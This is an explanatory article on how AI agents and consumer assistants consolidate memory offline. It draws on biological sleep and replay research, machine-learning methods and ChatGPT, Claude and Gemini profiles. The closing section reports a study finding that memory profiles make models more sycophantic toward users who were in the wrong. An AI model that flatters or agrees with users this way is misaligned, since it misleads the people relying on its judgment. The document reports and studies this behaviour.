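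Other evidence is weaker. Letta's sleep-time experiments mostly tested mathematics problems, a different task from keeping notes accurate. Escriva reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was good enough to write Chroma's wiki with help from a search agent, but he does not compare it with a larger model. Letta's *Subagents* no longer makes a recommendation, and a background agent uses the main agent's model unless the developer chooses another.

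### Shared blocks at Bilt

Bilt, an American company that rewards members for paying rent and shopping locally, uses a strong model to write memory and cheaper ones to read it. The company had 5.5 million members in February 2026 (Brady, 2026, *Bilt's new AI 'Neighborhood Concierge' takes on Amazon and other e-commerce giants*). According to a Letta case study based on interviews with Bilt's staff, strong models process members' purchases and activity in batches and write the trends they find into shared memory blocks. Faster models then use the blocks to recommend restaurants and other offers while a member is using the service. Each member has a group of agents for different categories, and Bilt had more than a million agents overall.

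Because the strong models work in batches, they can run for longer, and several agents can use the result without each analyzing the same purchases. But a mistake in the result can also affect all of those agents. Andrew Fitz, the project's lead engineer, gives the example of a person who often buys quick lunches. The system can infer that the person probably buys them for convenience at certain times of day. If it instead recorded that the person loves fast food, every agent that used the block could make worse suggestions, including the one choosing a restaurant for a date.

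That mistake would affect one member, whereas a change to the company instructions shared by all the agents could alter everyone's recommendations at once. Bilt's product managers and chief executive could already edit prompts without help from engineers, and Fitz says he could switch all users to a different model in a minute. The case study doesn't describe how Bilt tests such changes or reverses bad ones. Its evidence of quality is anecdotal. Some testers recognized themselves in the notes about their travel preferences, and the chief technology officer liked a restaurant that the system recommended. Letta, which sells the software, gives no comparison with Bilt's earlier scoring system.

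A developer can make a block of company instructions read-only so that no agent can change it. Letta applies this setting to every agent, so using it on a block that a manager maintains would lock out the manager too. For that block, the developer has to give the editing tools only to the manager. Programs outside the agents can also overwrite the manager's work, because Letta's update command replaces the whole block. A nightly import of customer data, for example, could erase everything the manager had added.

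A later version of Letta's *Shared memory* describes a newer form of shared memory that uses git folders belonging to the customer's organization. Agents have to upload their own changes and download each other's. This slows the spread of a bad edit and leaves a record of it, but the agents work from different versions for a time.

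## Sleep, replay and dreaming as models for consolidation

Letta's sleep-time agents and Anthropic's dreaming take their names from biology, and Ye and colleagues cite a theory of human memory as the reason for Auto-Dreamer's separate writer and consolidator. That theory explains why a brain needs time offline to absorb what it has learned. But its central argument is about networks that store everything in the same connections, and most agents store their memories as text, so it may not apply to them.

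### Two learning systems

McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, tried to explain a pattern in amnesia. People with damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, have great difficulty remembering new facts and events. They also lose memories from before the injury, in severe cases going back 15 years or more, but keep older ones. Two experiments found a similar pattern in rats. Rats injured within a day of learning something performed at chance, while those injured later did much better. Ordinary forgetting would have made the older memory weaker, so the memory must have changed between learning and injury.

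In complementary learning systems theory, the hippocampus quickly stores a compressed sketch of each experience. Later, including during sleep, it reactivates the experience in the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain. The neocortex learns from each reactivation by slightly changing the same connections it uses for perception, language and thought. After enough repetitions, it can produce the memory without the hippocampus.

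The neocortex keeps only what the reactivations have in common. McClelland and colleagues give the example of someone who watched Neil Armstrong step onto the moon during their grandfather's 70th birthday party. If the person later recalls Armstrong's words in many settings but doesn't recall the party, the neocortex keeps the words and loses where the person heard them. A memory store that merges notes can lose the source of a fact in much the same way, but a link to the session log would preserve it and takes only a few tokens.

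### Why fast learning overwrites

Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016), in *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?*, give two reasons for the neocortex to learn slowly. First, each experience is only one sample of the world, so small adjustments over many experiences give a better estimate of what is generally true. Second, the connections in the neocortex depend on one another, so a large change to fit one new experience can damage existing knowledge, a problem called catastrophic interference. In the paper's example, a person who meets a lion at a watering hole needs to learn from it at once, but making the neocortex learn that quickly could disrupt what the person knows about less dangerous animals.

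An invented network with two weights can show the problem. The network scores whether an animal can fly, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. An ordinary bird's score is w₁, and a penguin's is w₁ + w₂, because a penguin is also a bird. At the start, w₁ is 1, so ordinary birds are scored as able to fly. Each lesson corrects one animal's score by dividing the error equally between the weights in that score.

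| After | w₁ | w₂ | Ordinary bird | Penguin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning about birds | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A penguin lesson | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A bird lesson | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Another penguin lesson | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Many more of each | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

After the first penguin lesson, the network's output is correct for penguins but uncertain for birds. Two weights are enough to represent both facts, but training has to alternate between the two kinds of example to find values that satisfy both. This is called interleaved learning, and in the theory replay makes it possible by mixing old experiences with new ones.

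The 2016 update limits this argument to new information that conflicts with what the network knows. In one set of experiments, rats took several weeks to learn where to find food for each of six flavors. They then learned two new flavor-location pairs in the same arena from a single exposure to each, and still remembered them after researchers removed the hippocampus two days later. A simulated network trained on facts about animals likewise learned quickly about a new bird that flies, but slowly about one that swims instead.

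### Replay in sleeping rats

Wilson and McNaughton (1994) reported early direct evidence of replay in *Reactivation of Hippocampal Ensemble Memories During Sleep*. They recorded groups of place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular location, as three rats moved through an environment and during slow-wave sleep before and after. Cells that fired together while the rats were moving were more likely to fire together in the later sleep than in the earlier sleep. Cells that fired in separate locations showed no such increase. The comparison with earlier sleep rules out the possibility that the cells always fired together.

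That result concerned which cells fired together. Later studies, which Kumaran and colleagues review, found that cells fired in the same order as when the rat ran a route, but about 20 times faster. When other researchers disrupted the bursts of activity that carry replay, the rats' consolidation was impaired. This is better evidence than recordings alone that replay causes consolidation.

Replay also differs from the original experience. It favors routes to rewards, joins parts of different journeys into shortcuts the animal has never taken, and covers places it has seen but not visited. *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* adds that later research found consolidation involves more than transfer from hippocampus to neocortex, since part of it happens within individual brain regions.

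### Dreaming as unlearning

Crick and Mitchison (1983) proposed in *The Function of Dream Sleep* that dreaming in REM sleep, the stage with rapid eye movements and most vivid dreams, removes unwanted material from memory. A network that stores many overlapping memories can settle into states that match none of them, such as a blend of two. Crick and Mitchison suggested that random activity in REM sleep triggers these states, and the brain then weakens the connections behind them. They thought that trying to remember dreams might be unhelpful, because it could preserve what the brain was removing.

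In the same issue of *Nature*, Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer tested the idea on a simulated network. They started the network in a random state, let it settle, and slightly weakened the state it reached. After many repetitions, the network settled into false states less often, and its real memories were more equally accessible. The simulation shows that unlearning can work in a network, but it doesn't show that brains do it.

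In the replay account, offline activity strengthens the patterns it revives, while in the unlearning account it weakens them. The two could both be true, because much of the evidence for replay comes from slow-wave sleep and unlearning is a proposal about REM. The difference matters in practice for an agent's memory, because a system that copies "dreaming" could be adding associations or removing them.

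### Replay and dreaming in machine learning

Lin (1992) introduced experience replay in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*. An agent records what it did, what happened and what reward it received, then repeatedly presents these records to its learning algorithm. This lets the agent learn more from experiences that were rare or hard to obtain. Lin also warned that replay helps only if the environment stays much the same, because old experiences can otherwise mislead the agent.

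DeepMind used replay in its Deep Q-Network, which learned to play many Atari games at a human level. Successive frames of a game are very similar, so a network trained on them in order would mostly learn about the latest situation. Sampling from a buffer of past play mixes situations. Kumaran, quoted in R&D World, said that this keeps one run of experience from dominating what the network learns. This is the most direct borrowing from the theory, because neural networks have the interference problem that replay is supposed to solve.

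In its sleep phase, the wake-sleep algorithm (Hinton, Dayan and colleagues, 1995) trains a network on images the network generates, not on replayed ones. The network has two sets of connections. The recognition connections infer hidden causes from an input, such as the strokes in an image of a handwritten digit, and the generative connections produce an image from causes. In the wake phase, the network infers causes from real images and adjusts the generative connections so that they could reproduce the images. In the sleep phase, it generates images from randomly chosen causes and adjusts the recognition connections to recover those causes. The generated images are useful because their exact causes are known, which is never true of real images.

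*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that learns to write programs and has two sleep phases. While awake, it uses a neural network to guide its search for programs that solve a set of tasks. In the abstraction phase, it turns code that its solutions share into new functions in a library. In the dreaming phase, it trains the neural network on its earlier solutions and on invented tasks, created by running random programs built from the library. When learning to process lists, the system built functions on top of one another until it could sort a list by repeatedly finding the next largest element.

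DreamCoder's abstraction phase resembles a consolidation pass over notes, but it rewrites a solution only in ways that leave its output the same. When a model merges five notes about a trip, there is no comparable guarantee that the new note means the same as the old ones.

### Passes that change the weights

Two papers from 2026 apply the idea to language models by consolidating into weights. Lee, McLeish and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Need Sleep?*, use models that combine attention with fast weights, a fixed-size table of numbers that changes as the model reads. A simple version of the update is

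S(t) = α·S(t−1) + β·v·kᵀ,

where k is a pattern that labels the new item, v is its content, α is the share of the old table that remains, and β is the strength of the new entry. To read the table, the model multiplies it by a query pattern. The table never grows, so each new item goes on top of the old ones.

When the context window fills up, the model stops taking input and passes over the window's contents N times, refining the table each time. It then clears its KV cache and continues. Later answers take a single pass, with no written reasoning. Training adjusts the ordinary weights so that this process leaves useful information in the table.

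One test uses Rule 110, a procedure that repeatedly updates a row of zeros and ones, with each new digit depending on the old digit and its neighbors. The model reads four rows of 24 digits and loses direct access to each before reading the next. It then has to give the first digit each row would have after 32 updates. Guessing gets all four right about 6% of the time. A model with one pass got all four right about 10% of the time, with two passes about 20%, and with three or four more than 30%. The amount to remember was the same in each case, so the extra passes must have helped with the calculation.

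In that test, the number of updates never varied, so the model could learn in advance what to work out. A second task, Depo, removed this advantage. The model read a shuffled list of links that formed a loop of up to 75 points, and only then saw the question, which gave a starting point and a number of steps. With one pass, the model made little progress on questions of four or more steps. With two passes, it stalled at eight steps, and only the model with four passes began to improve at 16 steps.

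Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned two existing models on GSM-Infinite, a set of long arithmetic word problems with distracting details. Ouro, which has 1.4 billion parameters, rose from 41.9% with one pass to 61.5% with four on problems with six operations, and from 21.0% to 27.2% on problems with eight. Jet-Nemotron, which has 2 billion, gained 7.0 and 3.7 points respectively on the same problems with six passes. The question came before the text in these tests, so the models could use it to pick out relevant details. Letta's sleep-time experiments were harder in this respect because the model had to process the text without the question.

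These comparisons gave every model the same number of training tokens but not the same compute, since training slows roughly in proportion to N, so they don't show whether a one-pass model with four times the training would have done as well. The word "sleep" could also mislead, because the process starts when the window is full, as compaction does in Claude Code, and a user who asked a question at that moment would have to wait. The fast weights start at zero for each training sequence, so they hold a memory of one long input, not of an agent's whole history.

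Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, aim for more lasting change. Their main model, Hope, has a chain of blocks, some of which update their weights often and others rarely. The danger comes when a fast block updates and loses what it had learned. Before that happens, a consolidation phase transfers the knowledge in three steps:

1. The system calculates the fast block's new weights but doesn't apply them yet.
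2. It adds a small set of new weights to the next, slower block and freezes everything else. It then trains the new weights until the updated model gives much the same outputs as the old one, using text that the models generate themselves.
3. It applies the update and clears the temporary weights that earlier passes had added to the fast block.

This approach gives new knowledge its own weights instead of mixing old lessons with new ones. In the penguin example, this would be like adding a third weight that only the new lesson could change.

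In the dreaming phase that follows, the model writes practice texts about something it has recently read, keeps the most promising along with a few random ones, and trains a separate copy of itself on each. The model receives a reward for texts that improve a copy's test results, so it learns to write similar texts. While writing, it uses a randomly chosen group of weights, which is supposed to bring in unrelated knowledge as a dream might.

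Behrouz and colleagues tested whether the model had learned facts by asking it about passages it could no longer see. They based the dreaming phase on SEAL, the earlier self-training method in the table.

| Method | Accuracy after one passage | Accuracy after 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the passages | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Training on the passages without dreaming | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
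| Full sleep process | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| Without the random groups of weights | 48.0% | 44.7% |
| Without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |

Practice texts clearly help, since removing them lowers scores by 10 to 13 points. But SEAL already uses such texts, and the full process scores only 2 or 3 points higher than SEAL. Mixing in unrelated knowledge, the most dreamlike part, adds 0.9 and 1.5 points. The benefit of this step is uncertain because the 200-passage test has 974 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about 1.6 points.

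In a better test of interference, the model learned to translate two languages new to it, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A model that relied only on its context lost most of what it had gained. Hope with three consolidation stages did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately. The evidence for adding weights is weaker in mathematics. Removing the expansion lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score from 79.2% to 78.2%, a difference of about a third of a problem on a 30-problem set.

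### Sleep stages in a text memory

*SCM* (Shinde, 2026) imitates named stages of sleep in a memory stored outside the model. A small language model extracts concepts from each message, such as "user works in healthcare", and the links between them. The system scores each concept for novelty, emotion, relevance and repetition, and puts recent episodes in a buffer with seven slots. SCM's ablations, which remove one part at a time, can show whether the biological labels correspond to anything useful.

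In the stage named after non-REM sleep, SCM strengthens the link between two concepts from the same episode by 0.1 times the product of their importance scores, then multiplies the strength of every link in the store by 0.8. Shinde compares the multiplication to the weakening of connections in the sleeping brain. It preserves the ranking of existing links but weakens them relative to new ones, which enter at full strength. Without reinforcement, a link keeps about 11% of its strength after ten cycles. The stage therefore favors recent associations, which a programmer could implement without any reference to sleep.

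In the REM stage, the system takes five-step random walks along the links. It then adds a direct link between the first and last concepts of each walk, unless that link would contradict a stored fact. A final stage deletes concepts with low scores.

| Version of SCM | Facts recalled, out of 22 | Concepts stored |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 22 | 24 |
| No REM stage | 22 | 26 |
| No non-REM stage | 20 | 42 |
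| No importance scores | 18 | 55 |
| No deletion | 22 | 72 |

Importance scores and deletion account for most of the benefit, and removing the REM stage does not reduce recall. Shinde explains that the test covered only facts the user had stated, whereas the REM stage is meant for indirect associations. This explanation is reasonable, but there is still no evidence that the stage helps. The test is also small, and repeating it five times added little because fixed random seeds made every run the same.

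Other details make the results hard to rely on. Shinde reports that deletion removed 90.9% of unimportant concepts, but also gives the count as 45 of 50, which is 90%. To set the deletion threshold, the formula divides the store's size by its target size, multiplies the result by the standard deviation of importance, and subtracts that from the average importance. With an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the threshold is 0.4 for a store at its target size and 0.2 for one three times as large. A growing store would therefore delete less readily, though Shinde describes the opposite. The code isn't public, so readers can't check whether the results came from the formula as written or from one that matches the description.

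The paper's example of a useful dream is more worrying. A user works in healthcare, studies anatomy and enjoys hiking. A random walk passes through "medical school" and "physical fitness," and SCM links the job to the hobby. If the user later asks for outdoor activities related to their profession, the assistant can suggest hiking. Nothing the user said supports that link, and SCM checks only that no stored fact contradicts it.

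Sleep stages can have measurable functions in other kinds of systems. In *Phasor Agents*, Trappe (2026) studied small networks of oscillating units, where learning during activity can push all the units into the same rhythm. A separate phase for storing changes served mainly to prevent this collapse, and a REM-like replay phase raised success in a maze by 45.5 percentage points. SCM has no such risk of collapse because its links are database records.

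### Where the analogy holds

Storing memories as text avoids the interference that made the biological theory necessary. If an agent adds "penguins can't fly" to a file, the line "birds can fly" stays unchanged. Conflicts appear when the agent reads both lines, and similar entries compete for the few results a search returns. Rewriting brings back part of the interference problem. A fixed-size memory block resembles a table of fast weights, since a full block can take in a new fact only if something else is shortened or removed. The biological argument for caution therefore applies more strongly to a block that a model keeps rewriting than to a growing list of notes.

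A store can accept a fact permanently in one write, so it doesn't need to learn facts slowly. The two speeds still make sense because one session is only one sample. Auto-Dreamer did better on ScienceWorld when it consolidated after ten sessions than after each one, which fits the argument that general rules need several examples. The finding about rats that learned new flavors quickly suggests that a pass could immediately accept entries that fit existing notes and focus on conflicts. That could be a mistake for an assistant, because a wrong guess can fit an existing false note.

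An agent's session logs improve on biological replay in that they preserve the exact words. Claude's dream relied on that exact wording to correct its notes in *Pokémon Red*. The analogy with replay is also a reason to mix old logs with new ones. With ten new logs each evening and up to ten older ones chosen at random, nightly passes would process 190 logs over ten evenings, compared with 100 for new logs alone and 550 for rereading everything. A neural network has to rehearse broadly because there is no way to tell which memories a change will damage. If a memory store links its entries to their sources, a pass can do better than random rehearsal by fetching the logs behind the entries it is about to change.

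Limited capacity is a weaker reason to forget when storage is plentiful. Prompt space and the model's attention are still scarce, but an agent can drop an entry from the prompt and keep it on disk. MemDream's results support this approach, since lowering an entry's rank in searches worked far better than deleting it. Unlearning resembles this lowering of rank more than deletion does, because it gradually makes an unwanted pattern harder to reach.

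Research on biological replay is most useful for deciding which memories to consolidate, though it also points to a risk. Kumaran and colleagues describe a child who has met many friendly dogs and then one aggressive one. Replaying the rare event more often keeps the ordinary ones from overwhelming it. Similarly, a consolidation pass should protect a note about a severe allergy even if the user mentioned it only once. But replay is limited. *A model of bi-directional interactions between complementary learning systems for memory consolidation* describes experiences competing for it, so that one can crowd out an unrelated one. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that runaway replay may help explain post-traumatic stress disorder. An agent could develop a mild version of this if each retrieval made an entry more likely to be rewritten and each rewrite made it easier to retrieve.

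Designers should be most careful when copying the way sleep generates new material. A rat can test an imagined shortcut by trying it. In the wake-sleep algorithm, invented images train only the recognition connections, while the network learns its model of the world from real data. DreamCoder uses invented tasks to guide its search but builds its library only from solutions to real ones. SCM instead writes invented material into the memory used for later answers. MemDream is closer to the older methods because it uses invented questions to test its memory rather than adding them as facts. An assistant could do the same with Marta's trip by asking itself whether she can get from her hotel to Porto by ten, then checking the booking if it finds a gap.

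## User profiles written in the background by consumer assistants

Consumer assistants record both facts about a user that a document can confirm, such as a booking that shows which hotel Marta is staying in, and descriptions of what she is like as a person, which few records can confirm. A developer who runs one of Anthropic's dreams chooses the logs and can inspect the result, but many ChatGPT users have never set up its memory and may not know that a background process writes about them.

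### Stated facts and inferences

When a user writes "Remember that I'm vegetarian," the assistant stores a saved memory. A synthesized profile is a description of the user that the assistant writes from many conversations, without being asked to remember each item. It can contain the same fact if the user mentioned being vegetarian while asking for recipes. It can also contain conclusions the user never stated, such as "probably under financial stress" for someone who asked about overdraft fees, cheaper apartments and how to sell a car.

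The entry about diet can go out of date, but the user can correct it with one message. The entry about money may have been wrong from the start, because the questions could have come from a debt adviser, a novelist or a woman helping her father. Later conversations may never contradict it, since people rarely say that they have enough money, and the user can't correct it without knowing it exists.

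Inferences like this also go wrong because they ignore how common a condition is. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users are under financial stress, and that 60% of them ask about debt in a given month, as do 15% of the other 900. Then 60 users who ask are under stress and 135 are not, so only 31% of those who ask are under stress. It would be wrong for a profile to say that a user who asks about debt is "probably" under financial stress, and a later rewrite might drop "probably" and state it as fact.

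Google gave a milder example of a mistake, according to Android Authority's *Gemini can now remember your life, not just answer questions* (2026). The company warned that its assistant Gemini might conclude that a user loves golf when the user is only a supportive parent.

### ChatGPT's saved memories

OpenAI launched saved memories in April 2024. ChatGPT wrote them only during a conversation, which makes them online writes. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the announcement of its 2026 memory system, says that saved memories relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. The memories also stayed as written, so this one still described the trip as upcoming long after the user had come home.

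In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied data from 80 ChatGPT users who had requested copies of their records under European law and donated them to research. The records contained 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the users. ChatGPT had started 96% of these entries itself, and only 84 followed an explicit request such as "remember" or "add to memory."

The researchers searched for trigger words. All the examples they give are in English, but 60% of the participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. If the search missed requests in other languages, the true share of requested entries is higher, though it would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion.

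About 7% of the 2,050 entries, or roughly 144, contained what European law treats as special categories of data, such as health or religion, and 35% of the participants had an entry about their health. OpenAI's documentation says that it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive details unless the user asks. But even if all 84 requests had concerned sensitive details, about 60 of the sensitive entries would have been saved without a request. These counts are approximate because GPT-4o classified the entries, and it agreed with human annotators on the legal categories only 74% of the time.

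The paper also reports that 84% of entries were directly grounded in what users had written. That figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because it measures how many of an entry's words appear somewhere in the user's history, and a long history contains most common words. A second measure is more useful. GPT-4o rated how well each entry followed from the history:

| Rating | Share of entries | Example |
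|---|---|---|
| Stated or paraphrased | 77% | A user preparing for a job interview gets an entry recording the preparation |
| Logically inferred | 14% | A request for cheap meals that give more energy becomes a wish to improve energy through diet |
| Weakly supported | 5% | A request for bands like Nirvana becomes "User likes Nirvana" |
| Unsupported | 4% | A name that appears nowhere in the user's message |

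Some of the unsupported entries probably came from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't see. But the history GPT-4o read included earlier memory entries, so one mistaken entry could count as support for the next. Users with at least one entry had about 32 on average, of which about three received one of the bottom two ratings.

Slightly more than half the entries described a state of mind, mostly a wish or a goal. One recorded that a user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because of limited access to doctors and "financial constraints." Dash and colleagues studied only entries that ChatGPT wrote during conversations, so their results don't show how accurate its background profiles are.

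### From a list to a profile

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced the first version of dreaming, a background process that read a user's past chats to identify what might be useful later. The saved list remained in use alongside it.

The developer Simon Willison obtained a copy of his own profile by asking ChatGPT for the text under certain headings, word for word. He published parts of it in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* (Willison, 2025). The profile included his home town, Half Moon Bay in California, his programming projects, and how he liked ChatGPT to answer, and it described him as an avid birdwatcher with a fondness for pelicans. It also included statistics he had never typed, such as the age of his account, his average message length, and a rating of 30 of his last 121 messages as "good interaction quality" and 9 as bad.

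A model can make mistakes when it repeats its instructions, but it is unlikely to have invented details such as the build number of the app on Willison's phone. Many entries gave a range of dates for the conversations behind them. This is weak provenance, because the dates show roughly when Willison discussed a subject but not in which chat.

*ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* (Bonifacic, 2026) covered the current system, which OpenAI calls Dreaming V3, on June 4, 2026, the day it appeared. It builds on the background process, which OpenAI says had never been good enough to work without the saved list. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the result as a prose profile divided into categories such as work, hobbies and travel. Users can read a summary of it and correct it.

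Paying users in the United States got the system first. OpenAI says it made dreaming practical to offer to free users by cutting the compute needed to serve them by a factor of about five. In the break-even formula for sleep-time compute, that reduces s, the compute used for preparation, to about a fifth. Willison says free users had received some form of memory from past chats in June 2025, but OpenAI describes the 2026 system as the first version for them that met its quality standard.

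Dreaming also updates entries as time passes. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026." This fixes the most obvious fault of the saved list, which is that entries go out of date, but it turns a stated plan into an inferred event. If Marta cancels her flight to Lisbon by phone and never tells the assistant, Dreaming will record that she went once the travel date has passed.

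### What OpenAI's tests reward

OpenAI tested the three generations of memory on three tasks. The Decoder reports most of the scores, and Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* adds the 2025 score for preferences:

| Task | 2024: saved memories | 2025: saved memories and first dreaming | 2026: Dreaming V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
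| Staying current | – | 52.2% | 75.1% |

In the recall task, an answer scores well if it correctly uses a fact about the user. If a user asks what to buy for "my underwater photography setup," the model has to recommend equipment that fits the camera they discussed earlier. In the preference task, an answer scores well if it respects a wish or constraint, for example by suggesting vegetarian meals to a vegetarian. The third task uses questions whose answers change over time. A user who is back in California and asks for take-out should get nearby restaurants, not ones in Singapore.

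The gains are large, but the newest system still failed about 17% of the recall tests, 29% of the preference tests and 25% of the tests of keeping information current. Such failure rates would be dangerous for someone who relies on the assistant to remember an allergy.

OpenAI describes all three tasks as using questions for which memory should help. A system could do well on them and still bring up personal details where they don't belong, or store false information that the questions don't test. In the announcement, OpenAI doesn't report how many false inferences were made or whether the same language model answered in all three generations, so some of the improvement may come from better models rather than better memory. OpenAI designed, ran and reported the tests itself.

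One of OpenAI's sample answers shows how hard it is to define success. The user wants an itinerary for Singapore, and earlier chats showed that they like wildlife photography, strong air conditioning and quiet dinners. The personalized answer ranks hawker centers, the city's famous open-air food courts, last because of the user's "seating preferences." OpenAI presents this as a good result, and it may be. But a person who likes quiet dinners at home might still want to eat at a hawker center once, and a generic guide would have recommended it.

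### How Claude and Gemini compare

Anthropic's consumer assistant, Claude, used to summarize a user's chats into a profile that it updated every 24 hours. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic replaced this profile with short notes on separate topics, which Claude writes during the conversation, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. These are online writes, so for most users Claude's memory no longer relies on offline consolidation. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that only Enterprise plans still have the older version with the daily profile. Projects, which are separate workspaces for related chats, still get a background summary at the end of each day, and Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory* notes that users can edit it.

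The change to writing notes during the chat makes new information available sooner. If Marta mentions a new deadline, the assistant can use it in her next conversation without waiting for a nightly run. But this change doesn't by itself add a later step where the system rereads old notes and detects that a trip is over.

Google's Gemini draws on the widest range of personal material. It can use past chats and, if the user connects them, Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and search history. In Android Authority's example, Gemini might answer a question about tires by finding the car's model in an email and the tire size in a photo. A person's whole inbox wouldn't fit in the context window, so Gemini selects such details, a process Google calls "context packing." Much of this happens when the question arrives, which makes it retrieval rather than consolidation. Gemini also builds a lasting profile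 from past chats, and in November 2026 Google began letting users see and edit a summary of it.

| | ChatGPT | Claude (consumer plans) | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| When memory changes | Continually, in the background | During chats; daily for project summaries | Schedule unclear |
| Sources | Chats, saved memories, instructions, files, connected apps | Chats and tasks that Claude runs in the cloud | Chats, plus Google apps if the user connects them |
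| Separate projects | Optional | Always | Unclear |
| What users can see | A summary, and some of the sources behind an answer | A list of all topics | A summary in categories |
| What users can edit | The summary and saved memories | Each topic | Each line of the summary |
| What deleting a chat does | Can leave a saved memory made from it | Leaves the notes made from it | Removes one source, but a connected app may hold the same fact |

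The defaults differ too. Google wrote in *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* that Gemini used past chats by default, while access to other Google apps is off until the user allows it. 9to5Google (2026) reported that past-chat memory reached free users outside Europe in February 2026. The editable summary officially requires a paid plan and an adult user in the United States, but Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* that it also worked on a free account elsewhere.

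Claude's memory is on by default for individuals, but it leaves out sensitive subjects such as health, religion and politics unless the user allows them. A user who does so sees a notice each time Claude saves a sensitive detail. Claude does not save some details even on request, including criminal history and immigration status. The default also excludes useful information. In Anthropic's own example, a user has to turn on sensitive topics before Claude can remember a gluten allergy when it suggests recipes.

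### What a summary leaves out

OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT's memory summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources it doesn't display individually. A separate feature lists sources under an answer, such as a past chat or an email, but may not show everything that shaped the answer. So a user who reads the whole summary and finds nothing about money can't conclude that ChatGPT's memory contains no inferences about it.

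OpenAI could reply that few people would read a full record of several years of chats, and that a short page at least lets them catch prominent mistakes. Users can also ask ChatGPT what it remembers, but the model generates that answer too and may also leave things out. Willison saw the ratings of his messages only because he asked for the underlying text under its exact headings.

Some users preferred the old list of saved memories because they had written parts of it with care. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user says they treated saved memories as a "lightweight configuration layer" for the assistant. An instruction loses its value if a background process can reword it. OpenAI lets some users switch back to the list, but its help page does not guarantee the profile's wording.

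Anthropic's design avoids much of this problem because, according to the company, the list of topics contains everything in Claude's memory. As a different safeguard, Google's Gemini keeps a dated history of edits to its summary, so a user can check when a line changed, according to Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you*.

### Details that cross between parts of life

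Shortly after the 2025 update, Willison gave ChatGPT a photo of a dog and asked it to add a pelican costume. The resulting picture included a large sign that read "Half Moon Bay." When he asked why, ChatGPT answered that the sign suited the setting and that he had mentioned being there before. A model's explanation of its own output is weak evidence, but the profile he extracted did contain the town's name.

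The sign was harmless, and he had it removed with one more message, but he objected that he could no longer control what went into a prompt. He often tries silly requests and doesn't want them to affect his work. The profile also spoiled an experiment in which he asked a model to guess where a photo was taken. The model could already infer where he lived from his earlier chats, so he had to start again.

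More serious cases involve true facts that appear in the wrong context. Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* points out that a detail someone shares while asking for dinner ideas can resurface when they ask for help with work or finances. The example is a saved note that a user has depression and takes a particular drug. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) describes an older case in which Facebook automatically made a man a "Year in Review" video full of smiling pictures of his daughter, who had recently died. Checking the facts would not have prevented the harm, because the pictures were genuine.

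Separate projects are the usual remedy. Willison had asked for memory that stayed within a project, and OpenAI released it in August 2025. ChatGPT and Claude also offer temporary chats that don't add to memory. These controls work best for people who can predict which conversations they will want to keep apart, and someone with a single worried question about a medical symptom probably won't create a project first.

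Strict separation would also block useful connections. If someone mentions a nut allergy in a chat about recipes, the assistant should know about it when the same person plans a work lunch in another chat. So the assistant has to judge which details are relevant to each chat, and OpenAI's published tests don't measure how often it brings up irrelevant ones. OpenAI is more cautious in ChatGPT for Healthcare, where it turns the new memory off by default and tells users who turn it on not to enter protected health information.

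Dash and colleagues propose a defense on the user's side. They trained models to reword questions before they reach ChatGPT, so that "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a general question about strategies for quitting. More than 94% of the reworded questions no longer tied the sensitive detail to the user. But the method also removes information the assistant would need to tailor its answer, so it suits people who want less personalization.

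### Agreement with the user

A profile can also affect how an assistant judges its user. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested whether personal context makes it worse. Researchers from MIT and Penn State had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, during which each student asked about 90 questions on average. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?"

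The conflicts came from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the answers, and its labels matched the majority of three human judges 81.5% of the time.

Each model answered without context, with a student's full conversations, and with a memory profile written from those conversations. The last two columns show the estimated change in percentage points:

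| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | With full conversations | With a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
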